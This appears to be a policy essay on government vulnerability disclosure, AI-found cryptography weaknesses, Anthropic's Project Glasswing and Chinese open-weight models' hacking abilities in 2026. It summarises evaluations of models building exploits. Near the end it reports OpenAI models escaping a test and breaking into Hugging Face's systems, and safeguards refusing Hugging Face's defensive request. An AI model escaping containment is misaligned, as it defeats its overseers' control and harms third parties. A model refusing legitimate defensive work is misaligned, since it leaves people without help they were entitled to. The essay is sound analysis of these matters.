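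An agency with a good model also has less need to stockpile flaws. It could leave the printer program unsearched until it wanted to break into a particular ministry, then find a flaw and use it the same week. The board would have no stockpiled flaw to review, yet the program's other users would be just as exposed. The charter was written when finding a flaw was the hard part, and it has no rule about when to search.

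### Proposals to report more and to buy more

Older proposals for changing the process focused on who controls it. In 2016 Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, two former White House cybersecurity officials, recommended moving the secretariat from the NSA to the Department of Homeland Security, publishing annual reports and forbidding contracts that stop agencies from disclosing a flaw. The PATCH Act, a bill introduced a few days after WannaCry, would have written the process into law and put the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge of the board, but Congress did not pass it.

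Melissa Hathaway's article on disclosure in the age of AI, whose abstract Schneier reprinted in June 2026, focuses more on repair. She sees growing tension between the government's offensive and defensive interests, and wants governments and software makers to coordinate large-scale patching and invest in automated repair. Her proposal addresses the shortage of fixes better than a new chair for the board would, because a faster decision to disclose doesn't help much if the maker already has a thousand reports waiting.

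DeSombre Bernsen proposes bigger government budgets for exploits, a government-sponsored broker inside a federally funded research centre, and more research into generating exploit chains automatically. She also wants US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, to pay for work on flaws that are already public. She suggests exposing exploits that malicious actors hold, which would also help defenders because exposure usually gets the flaw fixed.

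The two sets of proposals conflict less than they seem to. A government broker could insist on receiving the technical details of every flaw it buys and the right to disclose them later. That would close the gap that the FBI used. Sellers would charge more for those terms, since they can't resell a flaw once it is disclosed. But if Congress paid for a larger supply of flaws and left the process unchanged, the most likely result would be more flaws kept under the classified exceptions.

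### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private and proves who sent them. In a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

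The weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards, a newer set of methods designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, and say there is no immediate threat to the public. On 2 December the NSA and two other US cybersecurity offices had also said that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". A separate NSA notice that day urged owners of national security systems to speed up the switch. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the notice's warning that the discoveries, together with quantum computing, present a "significant threat". The reassurances and the warning are compatible if the danger is still some way off and the switch takes years.

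Anthropic has published some results of this sort. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes improved attacks on two algorithms in detail, because the attacks did not affect any system in use. On 30 November, the company published more research, on a type of mathematics that many post-quantum methods rely on. It seems to decide what to publish by whether people rely on the thing it has learned to weaken, as a careful finder should.

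### The reported pause

News reports soon suggested that the government wanted more than careful disclosure. The NSA had asked both companies to stop this research, apart from a small team that would coordinate with the agency, people familiar with the matter told The New York Times, as reported in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). A Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), adds Google. Its two unnamed sources said Google's work had effectively stopped in November, and one said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei also heard of a request, but says it is unclear whether all the companies complied.

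Reuters' sources said the NSA was also considering stricter rules, under which people in the industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and the agency would see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

On 8 December the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against* (2026). It said its work with AI companies was meant to protect them from foreign spies. The statement does not deny a pause in one field, and DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked for one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right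 to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when". The request probably did happen, though its scope and legal force remain unclear.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argued against slowing discovery. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) accepts that researchers should hold back dangerous details while others prepare. But people trust an encryption method because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so stopping the attempts removes the reason for that trust. She also thinks nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few companies. She discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but this argument was standard among cryptographers long before AI.

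The best argument for a pause comes from EternalBlue. The NSA failed to protect its own tools, and AI companies have much less practice at keeping secrets from a foreign state. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work, and a spy can't steal a result that nobody has produced. The value of a pause therefore depends on whether an adversary is more likely to steal such a result from an American company or to find it independently.

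A long pause looks hard to justify, though a few weeks spent tightening security could still be worth it. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the pause has used up about two thirds of the lead.

### What two separate finds imply

The 2026 findings suggest that such weaknesses are unlikely to stay secret for long. Two companies made them independently within what they call "recent months". In the 1970s, by contrast, IBM researchers worked out a powerful code-breaking technique that the NSA already knew about, and they kept quiet at the agency's request. The technique stayed secret for some 16 years, until two Israeli cryptographers published it around 1990.

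But the evidence is limited. The companies did not say they had found the same weaknesses, and without dates outsiders cannot estimate a rate of rediscovery. The companies are also among the few organisations with models this strong, and their researchers may well have tested the same famous algorithms in similar ways. The findings show that a secret of this kind is unlikely to remain known to only one leading American lab, but not yet that a criminal gang or a Chinese company could find such weaknesses.

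Keeping a cryptographic attack secret, even briefly, can help defenders. A software maker can often fix a flaw in days, but replacing cryptography across the internet takes years, and publishing the attack early would leave everyone exposed in the meantime. The NSA had a weaker reason to keep the flaw behind EternalBlue secret, because Microsoft could have released a fix within months.

### Telling one's own government first

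Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about their cryptography findings before they told the public, as software makers do under China's 2021 rules. The agency that handled the findings is also the country's main code-breaker. Someone in Beijing or Berlin who relies on the same cryptography could reasonably find this no more reassuring than China's system.

The two American companies reported particular dangerous findings, whereas China's reporting duty covers every flaw a maker learns of. A mathematical weakness also has no single maker to tell. The clearest difference is that the US government then warned the public and pointed to a remedy, which reduces the weakness's future value to all spies, including American ones. The companies also acted well, since they restricted access to the findings and pressed users to move to safer methods.

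The NSA is harder to judge. The warning counts in its favour, but nobody outside the agency knows whether it has used the weaknesses or will. Switching to new standards protects only future messages, and according to the notice, adversaries are already storing encrypted information to read later. The NSA could do the same with foreign traffic, so a weakness may remain useful to it for years after everyone has switched.

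A compulsory first look would remove much of what still separates US rules from China's, at least for cryptography. The companies could no longer choose whom to tell, and the agency that received each finding would have a strong interest in using it. One safeguard would be to send every such finding through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where Commerce or Treasury could argue for disclosure. But the charter makes the NSA responsible for submitting flaws in cryptography that it has certified or approved, so the agency with the most to gain from secrecy would present those cases to the board.

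## Project Glasswing: early access for selected defenders

Eight months before the cryptography findings, Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws. It didn't release the model to the public. On 7 April 2026 it offered access to a few dozen organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything as good.

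Glasswing is a useful test of the argument that speed favours people who keep flaws, because it gave the faster tool first to people who fix them. Thomas Mosk, whose data on published flaws appeared earlier, used the programme to measure the value of a head start.

### What the model could do in April

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on exercises in which a model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level, where no model had completed any exercise before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the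 next best model.

The network had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The model failed a second simulation in April, but by mid-May a newer version had solved it in 3 of 10 attempts and the first simulation in 6 of 10, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

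These results are mostly about exploiting flaws. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen tests and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws. Epoch AI was much less sure that the model was better at finding them on a fixed budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Other AI tools had apparently already found the rest.

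### Who got access

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists twelve launch partners: Anthropic itself, Microsoft, Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business, the Linux Foundation, the chip companies NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Members could search their own code and open-source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

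On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the new members could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's ENISA also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

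Companies in China and Russia could not join at any stage. Anthropic already refused to serve either country, and in September 2025 it had extended the ban to Chinese-controlled companies based elsewhere. When a representative of a Chinese think tank asked for access, Anthropic refused immediately, according to a New York Times report cited in The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model*. Independent researchers didn't get the model either, although individuals find about half of all published flaws.

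### What the head start produced

Mosk compared 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners plus IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms that had published at least one flaw since 2024. He looked at the six months before and the six months after the launch. His method, difference-in-differences, measures how much faster disclosures grew in one group than in the other. If the Glasswing firms' disclosures tripled while the Chinese firms' rose by half, the estimated effect would be a doubling. This assumes that disclosures would have grown at the same rate in both groups without the programme.

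The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms'. The average Glasswing firm had published 29 flaws a month before the launch, so the rise amounts to about 36 more a month. The number of flaws that could do serious damage rose about two and a half times. The extra flaws also included types other than the memory-safety flaws that AI finds most easily. When Mosk repeated the analysis as if the programme had started a year earlier, he found no effect, as one would expect if the programme caused the rise.

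The 120% figure gives every firm the same weight, so JPMorganChase, which published no flaws, counts as much as Microsoft. Microsoft's disclosures rose from about 100 flaws a month before the launch to 592 between June and September, and Google's rose from 70 to 671. Using a method that gives more weight to firms that publish many flaws, Mosk found that disclosures roughly tripled relative to those of the Chinese firms.

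Mythos Preview's contribution to this is harder to measure because Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February, and the Chinese firms couldn't use that either. When Mosk separated the effects of the two models, the part he attributed to Mythos fell to about 63%. He also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel, and found a rise of only about 40%. That comparison had to stop in May, before the programme expanded, so it covers two months of access.

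The second comparison may also be too low, because at least one of the 26 firms seems to have had the model already. Mosk counts Cloudflare, an internet services company, as a firm without access, but Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs using Mythos Preview. Cloudflare publishes so few flaws that its inclusion can hardly have changed the result, but other firms on the list could have been among the unnamed members too.

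Outsiders' credited finds also rose, from 18 to 54 a month per firm, while those of the firms' own teams rose from about 4 to 32. Most of the outside increase came from people with no credited finds in 2024. Some of these finds may be Anthropic's own, since Mosk counts AI companies as outsiders, but many probably came from researchers using public models. Epoch AI (2026) found a similar surge at 21 large organisations, which published about 2,500 serious flaws in July, five times the monthly record before Mythos. It suggests that greater interest in looking for flaws caused part of the surge.

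Access probably raised the typical firm's disclosures by between 40% and 120%. Even a 40% increase would be large for a single tool in a few months.

### Were the firms able to keep up with repairs?

Mosk found no sign that finding more flaws slowed repairs. He used data from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to the software's makers. Relative to other makers, Glasswing firms fixed these flaws at least as quickly as before, and he could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The groups that package Linux for users still typically took one day to pass on a fix.

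However, these figures leave out flaws that were still waiting for a fix. The 13 firms made about 470 extra disclosures a month, while Anthropic and roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Publishing that many at 470 a month would take about 21 months. The comparison is rough because the larger number covers more organisations, but it suggests that many of the flaws the model found were still waiting to be fixed.

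The queue was worst for open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic had run the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, and people had checked 1,752 of the flaws it rated as serious. About 91% were real, though only 62% were as serious as the model had rated them. By 22 May Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

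### Where the outside researchers went

Once Glasswing launched, researchers who earn bounties from large companies had to compete with those companies' own AI models. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had received credit for a flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than researchers who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other companies outside China, and were just as likely to be active in a given month.

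The change was smaller than the percentages suggest. For researchers who had mainly worked on the Glasswing firms' code, the drop amounts to about one fewer flaw every two years, and part of it may continue a decline that began in 2025. The result is still encouraging, because it means companies without the model got some extra help from people the model had displaced. Mosk did not test whether attackers also moved to less protected software, which would be bad for the companies that make it.

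### Did it prevent any attacks?

Mosk's abstract reports that before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, this share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms' share. The chance that a flaw was a zero-day, which Mosk defines as one that attackers were already using when it became public, fell by about 70%.

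It would be easy to conclude that Glasswing prevented most attacks on these firms' products. But the number of exploited flaws didn't measurably change. The share can fall simply because the firms published more flaws that nobody was attacking, as these invented figures show:

| | Flaws published | Exploited within a month | Share exploited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 1,000 | 14 | 1.4% |
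| Disclosures double, no attacks prevented | 2,000 | 14 | 0.7% |
| Disclosures triple, no attacks prevented | 3,000 | 14 | 0.5% |
| Disclosures double, a third of attacks prevented | 2,000 | 9 | 0.5% |

The last two rows have about the same share of flaws exploited, although the programme stopped attacks in only one of them. In Mosk's raw figures, the average Glasswing firm's disclosures rose about fourfold, from 29 a month to 116. If attackers had exploited as many flaws as before, the rise in disclosures alone would have cut the share by three quarters, so it could explain the whole fall.

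Mosk acknowledges this in the body of the paper. He attributes the lower share to dilution and calls the decline suggestive rather than established. The decline is statistically significant after one month but not three when measured against the Chinese firms, and after three months but not one when measured against the 26 other firms.

The same objection applies to the zero-day result, because it is also a share of all published flaws. A fourfold rise in disclosures would cut that share by three quarters too, close to the 70% fall that Mosk found. In addition, makers often learn about a zero-day because someone has caught an attacker using it, which isn't how they learn about a flaw that a model finds by reading code. Adding thousands of such flaws therefore lowers the zero-day share almost automatically.

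If attackers had already been using many of the extra flaws, and anyone had noticed, the number of zero-days would have gone up. It didn't, so the model seems mostly to have found flaws that nobody was known to be exploiting. Fixing such a flaw prevents an attack only if an attacker would have found and used it later.

That benefit may be real but not yet visible. At 36 extra flaws a month for each of 13 firms, the programme added about 2,800 in six months. If attackers would eventually have used 1% of these, fixing them would prevent 28 exploited flaws, but over several years. Mosk expects any effect on zero-days to appear late, because most of the zero-days attackers used between April and September were probably developed before the launch. The 13 firms together also have only about four zero-days a month, which makes any effect hard to measure. His best estimate is that the number fell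 by about 30% compared with the 26 other firms, but the margin of error runs from roughly 70% fewer to 80% more.

Mosk's data would also miss much of the damage to secret stockpiles. Suppose a spy agency has been saving a Windows flaw for a crisis, and Microsoft finds it with Mythos Preview and fixes it. The agency can no longer use the flaw, but in the public record it looks like one that nobody ever used, even if the agency had secretly exploited it. Glasswing may therefore have hurt those who stockpile flaws more than Mosk could detect, though nobody outside those agencies can say by how much.

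There is better evidence on a different worry, that publishing so many fixes would show attackers where to look. Compared with the 26 other firms, the number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. The number that attackers used after publication didn't clearly rise, perhaps because attackers already had more known flaws than they could use. This is reassuring about the first few months, but the counts are too small to rule out a moderate increase in the number used.

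Mosk acknowledges the study's other limits. Anthropic picked some of the world's largest software makers, so they might have pulled ahead of the Chinese firms anyway. Chinese firms are much smaller on average and disclose flaws under different rules. The data show when a maker released a fix but not whether anyone installed it, so they can't show how much safer users became.

### Who should decide which software gets repaired first?

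Bruce Schneier and David Lie objected to the programme within two weeks of the launch, in an essay on Schneier on Security. They thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but they argued that a private company shouldn't decide on its own whose infrastructure gets defended first. People who depend on a hospital or a power grid would be harmed by its mistakes without having had a say. They also expected the model to work best on popular software like the code it was trained on, and worse on medical devices or regional banking systems. They wanted specialists in those fields to have access, since an attacker with the same expertise could benefit greatly from the model.

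A ChinaTalk episode whose guests included an adviser to Anthropic described Glasswing as an attempt to build a private version of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The comparison is partly unfair to Anthropic, which wanted members to fix the flaws they found, whereas the government's process lets agencies keep some flaws to use. However, the government's board has members with competing interests and a published list of factors to weigh. Anthropic published its general aims and some details about Glasswing's members, but no comparable rules for choosing between applicants.

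The White House soon became involved in Anthropic's decisions about access. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) reports that it opposed a plan to extend access to 120 companies. The administration worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve them, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), which also quotes Anthropic's denial.

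In June the US government went further and ordered Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, but defenders outside the US had learned that another country could suddenly take away their tools. Fortune (2026) suggested that the order would push users towards models they could download and run themselves, including Chinese ones.

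European governments struggled to get access to the model. Germany's cybersecurity agency had talks with Anthropic in April but couldn't test it, according to The Decoder. The Next Web reports that euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access for weeks before Anthropic agreed to admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, complained that Europe was "queuing" for a view of threats to its own infrastructure. CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, partly blamed Europe, arguing that Anthropic may have wanted to avoid fines under the EU's AI law. It also thought that Washington no longer fully trusted its allies.

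Competition gave Europe some leverage, because OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its new model while Anthropic was still under pressure, according to IAPP. A single company has much less power to decide who gets defended once a rival sells a similar model.

The exclusion of China is a harder case. A fix to Windows or the iPhone protects Chinese users as well as American ones, but software made in China does not benefit. In Mosk's data, most of the exploited flaws in Chinese products are in routers and cameras. Criminals hijack these devices in large numbers and can then use them to attack people anywhere, so leaving them unrepaired puts more than their owners at risk.

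But giving Chinese makers the model would have carried obvious risks. The 2021 rules would have required them to report every flaw they found in their own products to the industry ministry, which might have passed the flaws on to state hackers. The model could also have been used to write exploits for other countries' software. Chinese officials could make a similar complaint about Glasswing, since the NSA has reportedly used the same model. Neither side can easily check what the other does with it.

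### The case for keeping the model restricted

Anthropic said it held the model back mainly because it didn't know how to release it safely. In May it said that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing a model like this. A public release would have given attackers and defenders access at the same time, and attackers would have been ahead because fixing a vulnerability takes longer than exploiting it.

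This was a good argument in April, but only for a fairly short head start. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months. The advantage in finding flaws was probably shorter. By July an ordinary subscription to a rival's model was enough to find wp2shell in WordPress. Members that had found flaws in April but not fixed them by July had lost much of the benefit. Everyone outside the programme had spent those three months without the best tool.

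Anthropic later shared more of the benefit without handing over the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the newer Mythos 5 in the background and give the customer only a particular result, such as a suggested patch, so the customer can't ask the model to write an exploit. Some risk remains, because a description of an unfixed flaw is useful to an attacker too. But Anthropic's own code-scanning product is meant only for code the customer owns, which makes it harder to use against strangers.

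If something like this had been ready in April, Anthropic could have helped many more hospitals and small software makers from the start, though it would still have had to choose whom to trust with the full model. At launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from companies and governments might eventually run this kind of work. Such a body could publish its criteria and hear appeals from organisations Anthropic had turned away, but it would struggle to admit anyone the US government wanted to keep out.

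## Chinese models catch up: GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Tulongfeng

In June 2026, Anthropic expected other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. By the end of September, its researchers thought the Chinese company Z.ai had one. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer's controls.

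Anthropic has an interest in making a rival sound dangerous, and Z.ai in making its own model sound good. Independent tests mostly put the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, four to seven months behind the best American models at hacking. That lag is roughly how long defenders can use a restricted model before attackers get something similar.

### What the companies announced

The security company 360, whose head argued in 2017 that software flaws should stay in China, made the first claim of the summer. In June 2026 it said that Tulongfeng, a system it had not yet released, would be about as good as Mythos. IANS's *Vulnerability-Finding AI Races Toward Commodity Status* (2026), which calls the system Yitian Tulong, mentions no outside test of it, so Tulongfeng is poor evidence that China has caught up. If the system works, 360 could use it to search for flaws while nobody else has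 it, as Anthropic could with Mythos Preview.

Z.ai gave outsiders much more to check when it released GLM-5.2 on 16 June with its weights, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. Z.ai published no hacking scores for the model, but security companies soon tested it, and headlines said it had matched Mythos at finding bugs. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* concluded more cautiously that the model was useful for analysing flaws, but that nobody had shown it could match Mythos at exploiting them.

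GLM-5.3 followed on 14 August. Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes every improvement to further training, which included practice on hacking tasks in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai considered the model risky enough to hold back the weights for two weeks. Selected security partners could test it first, and KrASIA reports that Z.ai limited the model's most sensitive functions to partners and verified users.

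When Z.ai announced the model, it admitted that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public, as they now are. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with OpenAI's and Anthropic's lasting requirement that organisations register to use their most capable hacking models. Two weeks is enough time to look for serious problems with a model, but not to repair the software it can attack. Even the new deadlines at Google and Anthropic give most software makers at least 30 days to fix a flaw.

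### Crashing a program and taking it over

Z.ai's strongest result is on CyberGym, a set of test tasks from the University of California, Berkeley. Its page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, also gives scores on two tests of building exploits. All the figures in this table come from Z.ai:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
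| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in two hours (of 869) | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |

Fable 5 is the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. In Z.ai's own figures, its model comes first on CyberGym but well behind both American models on the other two tests.

CyberGym tests whether a model can write an input that triggers a known flaw. For the printer program, the model would get a rough description of the flaw and have to find a job name that crashes the program. *GLM-5.3* (2026), by noze, a software company that builds security tools, explains that the test has 1,507 such tasks and four levels of difficulty, depending on how much the model is told. In the original study, the same model solved 3% of tasks with the least information and 17% with the most. Z.ai doesn't state which level it used.

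Its lead is also too small to mean much. Z.ai ran the test once, and GLM-5.3 and Fable 5 were about 11 tasks apart out of 1,507. Chance alone could easily produce that gap. Epoch AI had already noted, when people compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, that tests on which every good model scores near the top can hide large differences in ability.

ExploitBench covers later stages of an attack than CyberGym does. It uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix, and earns points for each step towards a full attack. Crashing the program earns few points, reading and changing its memory earns more, and running the attacker's own code earns the most.

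The best-known independent result is for the older GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gave it 21.4 on ExploitBench, against 57.2 for Mythos Preview and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai's claim to have beaten American models on CyberGym concerns a different model and a different test. Both results can be right, because a model can be excellent at triggering flaws, which CyberGym tests, and mediocre at turning them into attacks, which ExploitBench tests.

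GLM-5.3 closed much of the gap on ExploitBench, scoring 54.4 against the 57.2 that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced four months earlier. The comparison is rough because Z.ai and CAISI ran the test separately, although their scores for GLM-5.2 were only three points apart. A score also doesn't show exactly which flaws a model can exploit, because noze notes that between 17% and 64% of the points, depending on the model, came from a flaw other than the intended one.

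GLM-5.3's results in outside tests vary widely by task. In *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026), Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested models on logic flaws that let a user see somebody else's data. GLM-5.3 found 14% of them, about the same as Opus 4.8, while Anthropic's newer Opus 5 found 59%. GLM-5.3 also did slightly worse than GLM-5.2, though Semgrep warns that results vary from run to run. These flaws don't make a program crash, so practice at causing crashes may not help much in finding them.

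The result is more worrying when the model starts from a published fix. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's source code but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each in computing. These attacks could have stolen files and saved passwords from a user who only loaded a malicious page. Mythos Preview had done similar work on Firefox's code engine earlier in the year, when that model wasn't available to outsiders.

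### How long the lead lasts

Britain's AISI measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding which closed model an open one matches and counting the months between their releases. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on 70 short tasks. On a long attack against a simulated network, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

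Later estimates are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 scores the same on Epoch AI's combined index of hacking ability as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that an open model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, had matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Moonshot released the weights in November, five months after Mythos 5 came out.

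So the lag seems to have shrunk since 2025 and then stayed roughly constant. It is slightly longer for hacking than for AI in general, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of four months. Even with a constant lag, the models anyone can download keep getting more dangerous, because the closed models they follow are improving quickly.

Measuring the lag in months may also overstate how much it protects people. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, took over a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, about the same as for one attempt with the best model. The 10% figure is uncertain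 because it rests on one success in ten, and on a real network the failed attempts might alert somebody. Still, the result suggests that an attacker with many targets can make up for a weaker model by trying more often.

Lower prices make this easier. AISI calculated that a long attack attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a weaker Chinese open model.

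A head start of around half a year lets a company like Microsoft repair a good deal of software, but it is too short for volunteer projects that already have more reports than they can handle. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the makers of 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for only 629, or about 12% (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the reports were recent, but GLM-5.3's weights had already been public for about two months.

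### OpenVuln and 2,436 flaws

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a tool for defence as well as attack. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that the company launched the model alongside OpenVuln, a service that uses it to scan code for flaws. Maintainers of open-source projects can have their public code scanned. Z.ai also opened a public register of flaws that its models had helped to find. In mid-August it listed 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, 1,097 of them critical or high in severity. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that some of the flaws were about 40 years old.

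These numbers don't measure what the model can do on its own. According to noze, the Chinese security company Clouditera submitted 56% of the findings, and much of the rest came from university laboratories and another security firm. People at these organisations presumably chose the targets and checked at least some of the results.

Only 53 of the 2,436 flaws were public when noze looked at the register, and the rest were under embargo. Embargoes are normal in coordinated disclosure and don't on their own mean that Z.ai was stockpiling flaws. Anthropic's total of 5,087 is not comparable with the 53, because it counts all the flaws the company has reported to maintainers, public or not.

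It is less clear who else receives the embargoed flaws. China's 2021 rules probably don't require Z.ai to tell the state about flaws in other makers' software. But after what happened to Alibaba over Log4j, Z.ai and its partners have good reason to share their findings with the industry ministry, whether or not they do.

### How caution can cost a developer customers

Suppose a security firm uses one American model for all its work. Most of its requests are routine, but 5% are for things a cautious model refuses, such as an exploit to test a customer's defences. The firm could use GLM-5.3 for only those requests, but it may find it easier to move all its work to the model that never refuses. The American developer would then lose all the firm's business because its model refused 5% of the requests.

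In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face wanted help investigating, but the safeguards on leading American models stopped them from assisting, so it used GLM-5.2, Axios reports. The request was entirely defensive, but it probably looked very similar to what an attacker would ask.

A government can also cause this loss, as the US order of June 2026 showed. The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. SecureWorld's *Alert* recounts that Anthropic shut off its two best models within hours, while disputing how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a White House adviser, blamed Anthropic for refusing to fix it on the government's terms. About two weeks later, the government let a first group of roughly 100 vetted American organisations use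 Mythos 5 again. During the shutdown, Z.ai had released GLM-5.2, which cost about half as much to run as its American rivals, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

Critics argued that the order gave customers a reason to switch to Chinese models without keeping similar tools from attackers. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) called the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to concentrate on securing their systems. That conclusion was premature in June, when GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview at building exploits. Uren's advice looks better after GLM-5.3, although even a few months' delay is useful if defenders use it to fix vulnerabilities.

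There is little direct evidence that the shutdown moved many customers to Chinese models. Z.ai's market value rose about tenfold between its stock market listing in January and mid-July, but investors had many other reasons to buy AI shares. The shutdown may have done lasting damage to customers' trust. IANS now advises companies to build their security tools so that they can replace the underlying model if export controls or price rises make it unavailable. A company that follows this advice can leave an American developer much more easily the next time it is dissatisfied.

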